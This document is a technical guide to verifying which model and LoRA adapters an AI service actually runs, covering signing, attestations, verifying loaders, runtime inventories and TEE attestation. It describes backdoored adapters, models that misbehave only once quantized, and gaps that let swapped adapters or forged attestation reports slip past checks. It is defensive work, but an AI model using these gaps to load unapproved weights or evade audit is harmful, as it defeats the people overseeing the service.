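An investigator could start with the digest of the served model and follow the records back to the tax dataset. If nobody had attested the merge, the records would stop at the merged model, and its origin would be unknown. Engineers disagree about whether the link to the earlier model belongs in the SLSA attestation or only in the AIBOM, but it matters more to the investigator that one of them contains the earlier model's digest.

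The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a new signature for every derived model. Its three-stage plan for adopting model signing starts with basic signatures, then links models to their sources, and finally adds detailed attestations that a company can check against its policies. The coalition warns that companies will have to work with suppliers at different stages, so some chains will have gaps.

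Merging is easier to reproduce than training because it is simple arithmetic. With the same files, program version and settings, an engineer can usually repeat the merge and get an identical result. If the company had the original base model and adapter, it could therefore check another firm's merged model without trusting the platform that produced it.

Some claims about a model's origin may also be directly testable. Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* describes a project to verify AIBOM claims, including a fine-tuned model's parent and its quantization method, by examining weights or querying the running model.

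### Standards in progress

Some of this work would extend formats that companies already use. OpenSSF (2025) announced that it was working with the Coalition for Secure AI to let model signatures include information such as training data sources and the hardware used. C2PA has a standard for tracing the origins of images and videos, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies that standard to datasets and models and has a section on fine-tuning.

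SLSA is drafting a track for dependencies. SLSA's *Dependency Provenance* defines a record of where a company got a component, which platform admitted it and what checks, if any, that platform made. The company could create such a record when it copies the tax adapter from Hugging Face into its own storage.

One draft in a collection from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), an internet standards body, defines standard claims about an AI agent's model weights and training data. The agent's operator could present these claims to other systems.

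*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain that runs from the training data to each answer. It is a draft submitted to the IETF by one author at a security company, with the stated goal of becoming a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft, and publication doesn't mean that the IETF endorses it. The March 2026 version expired on October 2, and no later version seems to have replaced it.

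In Sharif's design, the developer computes a digest of every training document and combines them into a Merkle tree, which produces one digest for the whole collection. The contractor could then prove that a particular tax guide was in the dataset without revealing the other documents. But this kind of tree provides no comparably short proof that a document was absent, so the contractor couldn't use it to reassure a client that none of the client's letters were in the dataset.

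The draft also includes an attestation for quantization, which links the smaller model to the original and records how much the weights changed in each layer. An unusually large change could be a sign of tampering. But Sharif cites research on models that seem harmless at full precision and misbehave once quantized. If an attacker prepared the original model so that ordinary rounding caused the harm, the recorded changes could look normal.

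The draft has no step for merging models or attaching adapters. Its deployment record has room for only one digest of the model's weights, and so does its signature on each answer. If the document assistant used this design and recorded its base model's digest, the signature on a tax answer would be the same whichever version of the tax adapter had produced it.

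## How can a service check and record what it loads?

Signatures and attestations protect the document assistant only if a program checks them before loading a file. In a cluster, such checks usually happen in admission control, which examines a workload's specification before letting the workload start.

Kubernetes (2023) describes how a cluster can check signed container images. When someone creates a pod, a controller checks the image's signature against the company's policy and rejects the pod if the check fails. Otherwise, the cluster downloads the image if necessary and starts it.

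The controller checks the pod's specification once, before the cluster admits the pod. When an employee later asks the first tax question, vLLM downloads and loads the adapter inside the running pod. Nobody submits a new specification, so the controller doesn't check the adapter. Google offers a service that also checks the signatures of running pods, but according to Google Cloud's *Use the Sigstore signature check*, it covers container images, and the tax adapter isn't in the image.

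### Three policies

A company can forbid runtime loading, allow it only from a store whose contents it verifies, or allow it freely and record what happens.

| Policy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid it | Reviewers can read the whole list of adapters before the service starts | A new adapter or version requires a restart |
| Allow it from a verified store | Adapters can change without a restart, but only to approved files | The company has to build the loader and keep the list of approved files up to date |
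| Allow it and record it | It works even when nobody can list the adapters in advance | A harmful adapter can act before anyone reads the record |

The first policy suits the document assistant, which has only three adapters. The second suits a company that trains an adapter for each of its 300 customers. The third may be the only practical choice for reinforcement learning, where a trainer replaces the weights every minute. A company that chooses one of the first two should still keep a record, because an investigator may need to know which version was in use at a particular time.

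### Forbidding runtime loading

For production, Red Hat recommends the first policy, in which engineers list the approved adapters in vLLM's start command and the server loads nothing else later. The service can still switch among those adapters. KServe puts the switching delay at about 1 to 5 milliseconds per request.

Graphics processor memory limits how many adapters a service can keep loaded. KServe estimates that an adapter typically needs 50 to 500 megabytes. At that size, keeping three adapters loaded would take at most 1.5 gigabytes, but keeping 300 loaded would take 15 to 150 gigabytes.

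The main control is to ban the variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`, which enables vLLM's endpoint for loading adapters. vLLM's built-in resolvers also require this variable, so the ban blocks both routes. Red Hat suggests policies that check for it in three places: the file used to build the image, the pod's environment variables at deployment, and the settings of every cluster the company runs. Red Hat's sample policy for the cluster check only reports violations unless an engineer changes it to enforce the rule.

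These searches could miss a startup script that sets the variable after the container starts. They also apply only to vLLM. SGLang is another open-source engine, and its guide *LoRA Serving* shows a server that accepts load commands once adapters are enabled, with no separate variable to search for. A company that uses both engines needs a rule for each.

Red Hat also advises companies to keep adapters in a private registry and pin them by digest. A comment in its sample command calls the adapter "digest-pinned", but the path contains only a version number, `approved-v1.2.3`. vLLM loads whatever is in that folder, so anyone who can write to the storage can replace the adapter before the next restart. Attaching a model package to the container by its digest, as a read-only folder, would prevent this.

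Red Hat's last control is a network rule that lets only the company's gateway and one administrative group of pods reach vLLM. The rule would not reliably stop a compromised sidecar (a helper container) or a developer who forwards a port from a laptop, though Red Hat expects it to stop both. Containers in the same pod share a network interface, so the rule doesn't apply when a sidecar in vLLM's own pod connects to the server. Forwarded traffic enters through the machine that runs the pod, and such rules generally don't block traffic from that machine.

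Red Hat also argues that network rules would stop a backdoored adapter from sending data out, but its sample rule covers only incoming traffic. Adding an outgoing rule to the vLLM pod wouldn't be enough, because when a model calls the email tool, vLLM only returns the request and the assistant's application sends the email. The company running the assistant therefore has to restrict what the application can send, and to whom.

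### Checking signatures before a workload starts

If a service loads models only at startup, the company can check their signatures then. Sigstore's Kubernetes add-on looks for a particular label on each new pod and, if it finds one, inserts an init container, which has to finish before the main container starts. The init container checks the model folder against its signature and the expected signer. If the check fails, the service doesn't start.

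KitOps' *Deploying a ModelKit to Kubernetes with the Kit Init Container* describes a similar approach for packaged models. The init container downloads the package, optionally checks its signature, and unpacks the files into a folder the service can read.

Such tools would have rejected a base model that someone altered in storage. They have several gaps, though:

- **Pods without the label.** Sigstore's add-on ignores them, and adding the label to a running pod has no effect until someone creates the pod again. A talk at a June 2026 developer conference, DevConf.CZ's *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), combined the add-on with Kyverno, a tool for enforcing cluster rules, to block workloads that refer to unsigned models.
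- **Other folders.** The add-on checks the path in its settings. In the early version that Sigstore describes, each namespace (a section of a cluster) could have only one group of settings. The company couldn't specify one signer for the base model and another for the contractor's adapter, so it would have to put both in one folder and sign that itself.
- **Restarts.** If vLLM crashes, Kubernetes normally restarts that container without running the init container again. vLLM then rereads files that someone may have changed since the check.
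- **Later downloads.** An adapter that a resolver fetches at noon didn't exist on the machine when the init container ran that morning.

Sigstore described the add-on as alpha software and also plans to support checks at admission. An admission check would reject a bad model sooner, but it wouldn't cover later downloads.

### A loader that checks every adapter

Under the second policy, the check has to be part of loading. The following pseudocode shows the steps. If any requirement fails, the loader logs the refusal and stops.

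```text
load_adapter(name, requester):
    entry  = approved_list[name]            # refuse if there is no entry
    folder = new_private_folder()
    download(entry.location, entry.commit, folder)
    files  = read_every_file_once(folder)   # use only this copy from now on

    require digest(files) == entry.digest
    require signature_is_valid(files, entry.signer)
    require entry.base_digest == digest_of_running_base

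    log("loading", time, pod, requester, name,
        entry.digest, entry.base_digest)
    engine.load(name, files)                # the bytes just checked
    log("loaded", time, pod, name, entry.digest)
```

The approved list maps a name such as `tax` to an exact digest, and only the company's reviewers should be able to change the list. The digest covers the adapter's configuration file as well as its weights. The private folder keeps other programs from altering the download.

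The signature check matters mainly if the list allows the contractor's newer versions without a fixed digest.

The third requirement catches an adapter that the contractor made for other base weights. *BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that look up information in a separate memory table, includes a verifier with a similar check, in which a signed manifest ties the memory file to its model version. Checking the memory file alone would not have caught the study's attack, which left the table unchanged and altered the weights that connect it to the model. The full check accepted the original model and rejected the altered one. An adapter loader likewise needs the digest of the base model, since an attacker could change the base weights without changing the adapter.

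The loader writes its first log entry before it loads anything. If the service crashes halfway through, an investigator can still see which file it was loading.

### Checking one copy and loading another

A program can do every check correctly and still load the wrong bytes. Suppose the loader computes the digest of `/adapters/tax`, finds that it matches the expected value, and passes the path to the engine, which opens the files itself. If someone replaces the files after the check but before the engine opens them, the engine loads the replacements, and the log contains the digest of the originals. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

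A loader can easily leave a gap between checking a file and using it. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn about this gap and design a system to close it. But their sample Python loader reads a model file to compute its hash, then passes the file's path to a second function that opens the file again.

The two copies can also be on different machines. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download a model from its catalogue and check the signature on that copy. NVIDIA's NIM server downloads the model separately and compares it with internal checksums. A valid signature shows that the user's copy is genuine, but the user would have to confirm that both copies have the same digests to know that this also holds for the running service.

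In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) built a loader that reads the base model, tokenizer and adapter into memory, checks them there, and gives the engine those same bytes. The loader doesn't reopen the files, so changing them on disk after the check doesn't affect what the engine receives. The adapter arrives encrypted, and its decrypted weights never go to disk.

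In tests with three models, this loader rejected packages with the wrong identifier, digest, key or size. The researchers don't report trying to swap a file between the check and the load, but the loader is designed to read the file only once, so a swap after the check would not change what it loads.

Li and colleagues also point out that an adapter can load correctly and have no effect, for instance if its scaling factor is zero. In a small test on two of the models, setting the factor to zero gave exactly the same output as turning the adapter off. A company can catch this by asking the model a test question after each load and comparing the reply with the adapted model's known answer.

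Building the same loader for vLLM is harder, because a vLLM resolver has to return a path. The closest equivalent is a separate program that downloads and checks each adapter, then stores it in a folder that vLLM can read but not change, and a resolver that returns a path in that folder. vLLM still opens the files again after the check, but only the checking program could have changed them.

Two of vLLM's settings could undo this protection. The variable that enables resolvers also opens the loading endpoint, so the company has to block outside access to that endpoint. If the ordinary Hugging Face resolver is also on, vLLM may try it after the verifying resolver rejects an adapter and load the adapter anyway, so the company should enable only the verifying resolver.

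### What the checks cost

Hashing takes time in proportion to a file's size. Sigstore's *Model Signing* reports how long its program took to verify a 14-gigabyte model, with each test run once. The last column scales those times to a model ten times as large.

| Machine and method | 14 GB, measured | 140 GB, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 48 virtual processors, with the work split among them | 1.8 seconds | 18 seconds |
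| The same machine, hashing the folder as a tree | 11.8 seconds | About 2 minutes |
| 2 virtual processors, either method | About 2 minutes | About 20 minutes |

Hashing a 35-megabyte adapter takes only 0.03 seconds at the middle rate of about 1.2 gigabytes per second. The rest of the verification takes longer, since Sigstore took 0.6 seconds to verify even an 8-kilobyte model on the larger machine. The first employee to ask a tax question might therefore wait most of a second longer. Later questions use the adapter already in memory and need no new check.

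Checking a large base model's hash can take longer than loading the model. In *FlashBoot* (2026), two existing loaders took 45 to 67 seconds to load 217 gigabytes of weights already in a server's main memory. Hashing that much data would take between 28 seconds and 3 minutes at the first two rates in the table. This comparison is rough because the measurements come from different machines.

Some published estimates of verification time are too pessimistic. Spoczynski and Melara write that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to verify 100 gigabytes. But they also estimate that verifying 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours, which implies 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second. At that rate, 100 gigabytes would take 36 to 72 seconds.

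Graphics processors can hash much faster. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) computes a model's digest after its weights reach the graphics processor's memory. This also helps with the problem of two copies, because the digest covers the weights that the model will use. The method also works when data moves straight from storage to the graphics processor, bypassing any check on the main processor.

In Sentry's tests with the SHA-3 hash function, its tree-based method on a graphics card was up to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. With SHA-256, the speedup on the same card was at most 30 times, because ordinary processors have special instructions for that function. Sentry hashes the weights in blocks and combines the results in a tree, so its digest doesn't match the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest. The contractor would have to sign a digest computed with Sentry's method.

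### Comparing the running service with the declared list

Under the third policy, the company relies on its runtime inventory. Let $D$ be the set of components the company has declared and $O$ the set it has observed in the running service. The difference $O \setminus D$ is the set of components it has observed but not declared.

For the document assistant, $D$ combines the SBOM with the models in the deployment specification. The table shows part of both sets for one Thursday, with a shortened digest or a version number after each name. Someone replaced the contracts adapter at 11:30 that day.

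| Component | Declared, $D$ | Observed, $O$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | base@b1 | base@b1 |
| Support adapter | support@s1 | support@s1 |
| Contracts adapter | contracts@c1 | contracts@c1, then contracts@c2 |
| Tax adapter | No entry | tax@t1 |
| Document-parsing package | No entry | parser@2.4 |

$$O \setminus D = \{\text{contracts@c2},\ \text{tax@t1},\ \text{parser@2.4}\}$$

None of the three is necessarily an attack. The engineers meant to use the tax adapter, so they can review this version and add it to the list. They can move the parsing package into the image. The new contracts adapter is the most urgent, because nobody expected it to change.

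If the inventory contained only names, comparing two versions would reveal only the tax adapter and the parser, not the replacement. The SGLang guide has a real example that unloads a rank-4 programming adapter called `lora0` and loads a rank-256 adapter for database queries under the same name, so lists of names taken before and after would be identical.

The set $O$ also has to cover a period of time and every pod. Red Hat suggests an alert when vLLM's list of models changes unexpectedly. If a monitoring program reads that list once a minute, it has a one-in-six chance of noticing an adapter that stays loaded for ten seconds. A log of every load and unload would record that adapter.

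The opposite difference, $D \setminus O$, contains components that were declared but not observed. An adapter may be in this set because no employee asked for it, or because the monitoring failed.

A program can also act on the comparison immediately. *SBOM.EXE* (2024) does this for Java, where programs load their code in units called classes. It intercepts each class as the program loads it, computes a checksum, and looks for a match on a list made in advance. If it finds no match, it stops the program and reports the incident. An unknown class could come from an attacker or from a gap in the list, so a company that uses this method needs a nearly complete list. An adapter loader can instead refuse a single adapter and keep the service running.

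Finding no difference between the approved and loaded components doesn't show that a service is safe, since reviewers may have approved a harmful adapter. Rozen (2026) points out in *What is an AI-BOM?* that an attacker can also misuse approved tools without adding any component. Rozen's company sells software that watches for such misuse, but the argument still holds.

### What outside monitoring can see

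If an engine doesn't record digests, the company has to work out $O$ from outside the engine. Monitoring programs often use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the operating system's kernel. They can record when a process opens a file, starts another process or makes a network connection, without changes to the monitored software.

*Bomfather* (2025) uses this approach to find dependencies that programs load at runtime, and its method extends to the modules that Python imports. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a system that records which files a container uses in a controlled environment, then compares the container's later behaviour with that baseline. Rozen says a commercial eBPF sensor uses 1–2.5% of processor time, but doesn't describe how the company measured it.

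This kind of monitoring works better for packages than for adapters:

| Event | Files | Processes | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The startup script installs the parsing package | New files in Python's package folder | pip starts | A connection to PyPI |
| vLLM imports Python code stored beside the base model | vLLM opens the files | Nothing, since the code runs inside vLLM | A connection to the hub, if vLLM downloads the code |
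| The resolver loads the tax adapter | vLLM writes the files, then opens them | Nothing new | A connection to Hugging Face |
| Someone overwrites the contracts adapter and reloads it | A write and a new read at the same path | Nothing new | Perhaps a load command from a familiar address |
| A trainer sends an adapter straight into memory | Nothing | Nothing new | Traffic from the trainer, if it is on another machine |

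When someone overwrites the contracts adapter, a monitor that records only paths will list the same file as before. The monitor could compute a digest each time vLLM opens the file, but the file might change again before vLLM finishes reading it. That would repeat the mistake of checking one copy and loading another.

Some reinforcement-learning systems send an adapter's weights to SGLang from memory, so there is no file to inspect. A network monitor might detect a large transfer, but encryption would normally hide its contents. If the trainer runs on the same machine as the server, the weights may not cross the network at all. Red Hat's suggested alert for unfamiliar callers wouldn't help, because the trainer contacts the server all day and would be a familiar caller.

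The engine is the best place to keep the inventory, since every adapter has to pass through it. Existing tools provide part of what is needed. AIBrix keeps a history of each declared adapter's status, with times and reasons for every change. When NVIDIA's Dynamo runs vLLM, a request to `/v1/loras` returns a list of the adapters loaded at that moment. The engine would have to add a digest of the bytes it received, the adapter's scaling settings, the digest of the base model, and who asked for the change.

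The engine should also record the adapter's digest with each answer. If the contracts adapter gave bad advice at 11:20, an investigator could look up the exact version, and test it if the company had kept a copy. The engine should send these entries to another machine as it writes them, because an attacker who controlled the pod could edit a log stored there.

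## Can hardware prove to an outsider which model and adapter are running?

Suppose the company lets a client upload its own contracts to the document assistant and promises that only the approved contracts adapter will process them. The client can't log in to the server, and the company writes the inventory of what the server loaded. Signing the inventory wouldn't prove to the client that it is accurate. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that when a model's answers come with signed receipts, the signer is the party the customer wants to check, and the same problem applies here.

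Hardware attestation addresses this by signing with the processor's own key, which the company isn't supposed to be able to read.

### How a processor vouches for software

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer. The processor isolates it and encrypts its memory, so even the machine's administrator can't read or change what is inside. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which can run an ordinary serving engine.

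Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes the basic exchange between such a machine and an outsider. With the connection check that Li and colleagues use, it works like this:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the TEE computes a digest of its initial contents, called a measurement.
2. The client connects to the service and sends a random number.
3. The TEE returns a signed report with the measurement, the random number and a digest of the key that secures the connection.
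4. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with an expected value.
5. If both checks pass, the client sends its contracts over that connection.

The random number stops the company from reusing an old report, and the connection key stops it from forwarding a genuine report from one machine while a different machine answers.

The client can compute the expected value itself if the software is open source and always builds to identical files. If the software is secret, the client has to get that value from the company, and a match shows only that "something with this digest" is running, as Imamura puts it.

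Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Intel (2026) documents a joint check for TDX machines with NVIDIA's H100 or B200 GPUs. Intel's service verifies the CPU's report, sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and returns one token with both results. Intel warns that checking the GPU alone isn't enough, because the virtual machine controls the data and computations that reach it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the CPU and GPU also encrypt the link between them.

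Intel's sample token gives the GPU's driver and firmware versions and shows that debugging is off. It has no field for the model's weights, so two servers with different adapters could both pass this check.

A client should also find out whom a particular setup protects. NVIDIA describes one for AI labs on dedicated machines, in which the lab doesn't have to trust the owner of the hardware. The lab's own administrators "remain trusted", so the setup doesn't help a customer who doubts the lab.

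### Why a measurement at launch misses the adapter

TDX keeps the launch measurement in a register called MRTD, which Linux kernel documentation (2025) defines as a measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents. The tax adapter arrives hours later, so MRTD has the same value with or without it. MRTD normally doesn't cover the base model either, because the engine reads those 14 gigabytes from a disk after the machine has started.

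The company could instead put a list of approved digests, and a loader that rejects any file not on the list, into the software that the machine measures as it boots. Li and colleagues' measured system includes both their loader and its manifest. A client who checks such a system learns which files it could load. That is almost enough to identify the running model and adapter if the service has only one adapter, but if it has 300, the client still can't tell which of them the service has loaded. The measurement that clients should expect also changes whenever the company approves another adapter.

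### A register that software can only extend

TDX has four more registers, called RTMRs, that software can update while the machine runs. A patch on the Linux kernel mailing list (2025) compares them to the registers in a TPM, a security chip found in many computers. A program can't set such a register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{file}))$$

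Here $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. TDX uses SHA-384, so every value is 48 bytes. Since version 6.16, Linux has let programs extend an RTMR by writing a digest to a special file.

Let $b$ be the digest of the base model and $t$ the digest of the tax adapter, and suppose the register starts at $R_0$. Loading the base and then the adapter gives

$$R_1 = H(R_0 \,\|\, b)$$

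$$R_2 = H(R_1 \,\|\, t)$$

The final value depends on both files and the order in which they load. We can see this with a toy rule that, instead of hashing, triples the old value and adds the new digest. If the register starts at 0, $b$ is 5 and $t$ is 8, loading the base first gives 5 and then 23, while loading the adapter first gives 8 and then 29.

A service could load 20 adapters in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, so the client can't prepare a list of acceptable final values.

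When the service unloads the tax adapter, the register doesn't return to $R_1$. Nobody can run a real hash function backwards to remove $t$, and the register accepts only further extensions. Its value therefore reflects everything the loader has recorded since the machine started, including adapters no longer in memory.

### Reading the register with an event log

The client needs a list of the events behind the value. The loader can write a line for each event and extend the register with the digest of that line, which lets it record unloading as well as loading. For one Thursday, with shortened digests, the log might look like this:

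```text
1  start    engine
2  load     base       b1
3  load     contracts  c1
4  load     support    s1
5  load     tax        t1
6  unload   tax        t1
7  replace  contracts  c2
```

To check the log, the client starts from the register's initial value, extends it with the digest of each line in turn, and compares the result with the register in the signed report. If the company deletes line 7 or changes `c2` to `c1`, the two values won't match. The log can therefore be stored on an ordinary disk. The first line matters because a crash of the serving engine empties the engine's memory but doesn't reset the register.

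Someone has to write the software that keeps this log. Firmware code from Intel (2025) both extends a register and adds a log entry in one function. The Linux patches that Xing (2025) proposed in *tsm* for the same registers extended them without adding a log entry, as a reviewer noted.

Linux's IMA component also logs the digests of files as programs access them and extends a register with each entry. With a suitable policy, it could record the tax adapter when vLLM opens the file. But a program can open a file without using it, and IMA would miss an adapter that a trainer sends straight into memory.

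The register makes it hard to remove an entry, but it doesn't ensure that the loader adds one. A loader could record the approved contracts adapter and load another. The client therefore has to examine the loader's code and confirm from the boot measurements that this code is running. Imamura applies the same reasoning to secret weights behind an open-source server, where the outsider trusts the reported digest because they have checked the program that computed it.

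This reasoning fails if anything can bypass the loader. An open vLLM load endpoint would bypass it, and an administrator with a command line inside the virtual machine could too. Li and colleagues disabled consoles, debugging tools and the loading of new kernel modules in their virtual machine.

### Which adapter answered?

At the end of that Thursday, the log shows that `support` and the new version of `contracts` were in memory, but not which adapter answered the client's question. To show that, the service has to send a signed statement with each answer. The statement has to contain the digests of the question, the answer, the base model and the adapter, along with the adapter's scaling settings. The signing code should record the adapter the engine actually selected, not the one named in the request.

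Three systems from 2026 can prove part of this to an outsider. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests several operations on language models, including single answers and whole chat sessions. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) lets several parties query a model about private data. Both used TDX with an NVIDIA H100. Li and colleagues ran a base model with a private adapter on the CPU alone.

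| System | What the evidence covers | Measured cost | Treatment of adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Question, model, tokenizer and answer | 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5 for one answer; 256 instead of 227 for a session of 50 prompts | A field for them in fine-tuning records, but not in answer records |
| Duddu and He | Inputs, model and answer | 58 to 65 seconds to hash the model at startup, then at most 0.13% in the question-answering test | One adapter, measured with the base model at startup |
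| Li and colleagues | Boot software and connection, with a loader that checks the base model, tokenizer and adapter | 0.23 to 0.27 seconds per request on the larger of two test machines | One per virtual machine |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report figures for Llama 3.1 8B. For a single answer, hashing took about 27 seconds, nearly all of the delay, while the chips' attestations took less than one second. In the session, the system spread that delay over 50 prompts, and the total time rose by 13%. The paper gives 11% because it divides the extra time by the new total instead of the original.

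Duddu and He avoid repeated hashing by measuring the model once. They also create a signing key inside the TEE, have the hardware attest that key, and use it to sign later answers. This cut the recurring overhead from 0.07–0.13% to 0.003–0.005%. The baseline includes a second model that takes 8.6 seconds to check each answer for leaks, so these percentages would be higher for a plain chatbot.

Li and colleagues allow only one adapter per service, so there is no doubt about which one answered. As a result, customers can no longer share a base model in memory. The 8-billion-parameter service used about 29 gigabytes, so 300 customers with separate adapters would need roughly 9 terabytes. It was also slow, averaging 11 seconds per request. In a separate comparison using the same software on both chips, a GPU in its protected mode generated text about 37 times as fast as the protected processor.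 The client can trust answers that arrive over the attested connection, but an auditor who wasn't connected would need a signed record like the one from Duddu and He.

None of the three was built for a service that swaps adapters while it runs. The extra hashing would take little compute, because adapters are small and the service could reuse the base model's digest. Changing the engine to report every load and which adapter produced each answer would be harder.

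*AttestLLM* (2025) is stricter and covers models on users' own devices. It repeatedly checks randomly chosen layers and watches the memory that holds the model. If someone modifies that memory, for example by adding a LoRA adapter, it blocks the model from running. This works for a device with one approved model, but it would also block the document assistant's legitimate adapters.

### What if the operator can attack the hardware?

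All of this evidence depends on the secrecy of the signing keys. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both exploit the fact that current TEEs encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail can extract the key that TDX's signed reports depend on. An attacker with such a key can sign a report about software that never ran. Imamura puts the cost of the attack equipment at under a thousand dollars.

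This objection is serious when the company owns its servers, because the party the client wants to check has physical access to them. A proper fix requires changes inside the processor, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for them as unrealistic.

In reply, Imamura suggests using machines run by a neutral party, such as a cloud provider that keeps its customers out of its data centres. This makes the attack much harder on those machines. But an attacker could still sign a false report with a key stolen from a server elsewhere, so the client also needs evidence that the report came from the provider's hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes this kind of assurance for protected virtual machines.

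Physical security doesn't stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only method for extracting a root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their report-signing keys. When an update can repair a flaw, the chip maker can revoke the old version, and reports signed under it will fail verification. Updates are less effective once an attacker has a chip's root secret. A cautious client could refuse all reports from Milan processors.

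Side-channel attacks infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory use. Li and colleagues cite TDXploit, a 2025 attack that follows a protected program step by step and observes how it uses the processor's cache. Attacks like this mainly threaten the privacy of the client's contracts. They would undermine the evidence about which adapter is running only if they exposed a signing key or let the attacker change the software. Chantasantitam and colleagues verified their protocol with a formal proof tool, but they assumed the hardware works and excluded physical attacks, so the proof does not cover TEE.fail.

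### Dependence on the chip makers

Even without an attack, the client has to trust the companies that design the chips, write their firmware and issue their certificates. *FlashProve-Next* objects that attestation moves trust to these vendors and ties a service to particular GPUs, which leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

Using hardware from several vendors doesn't necessarily help. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests from Apple devices on attested servers, and in June 2026 Apple announced an extension to Google Cloud that uses Intel, NVIDIA and Google hardware. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that this adds independent sources of evidence, but also more firmware and supply chains that users must trust. Intel's joint check with NVIDIA also returns an error instead of a token if NVIDIA's verification service is unavailable and the operator hasn't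 set up a local verifier.

The main alternative to attestation is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. It removes the need to trust the chip, but it is slow to produce. *FlashProve-Next* reports that an earlier system, FlashProve, took 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary server takes to process the prompt. Such proofs also cover a simplified version of the model's arithmetic, whose output can differ from the real engine's on long texts. For a busy service, attestation is more practical, provided the client accepts its assumptions about hardware.

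### Keeping the expected values current

A client that compares measurements needs an up-to-date set of acceptable values. Before one of Li and colleagues' tests, an automatic update changed three entries in their virtual machine's boot records. Although the hardware was fully up to date, the verifier withheld the adapter's decryption key. This was correct, since nobody had approved the new boot software, but it would have caused an outage in a live service.

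GPUs add more versions to track. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists supported combinations of GPU, firmware and driver, and warns that operators can't return to some older firmware after an upgrade. The company should therefore publish new expected values before it installs an update, and keep the old ones valid until every server has the update.

Tools can do part of this work. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists one that computes the expected launch measurement of an AMD virtual machine. Apple records its approved releases in a public log that no one can rewrite without detection, and a device checks that a server's measurement is in the log before giving the server the key to its request. The company could keep a similar public log of the assistant's software and each adapter it approves. When `c2` appeared in Thursday's log, the client could then look it up in the public log and,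 if it found no entry, ask why the company had replaced the contracts adapter.
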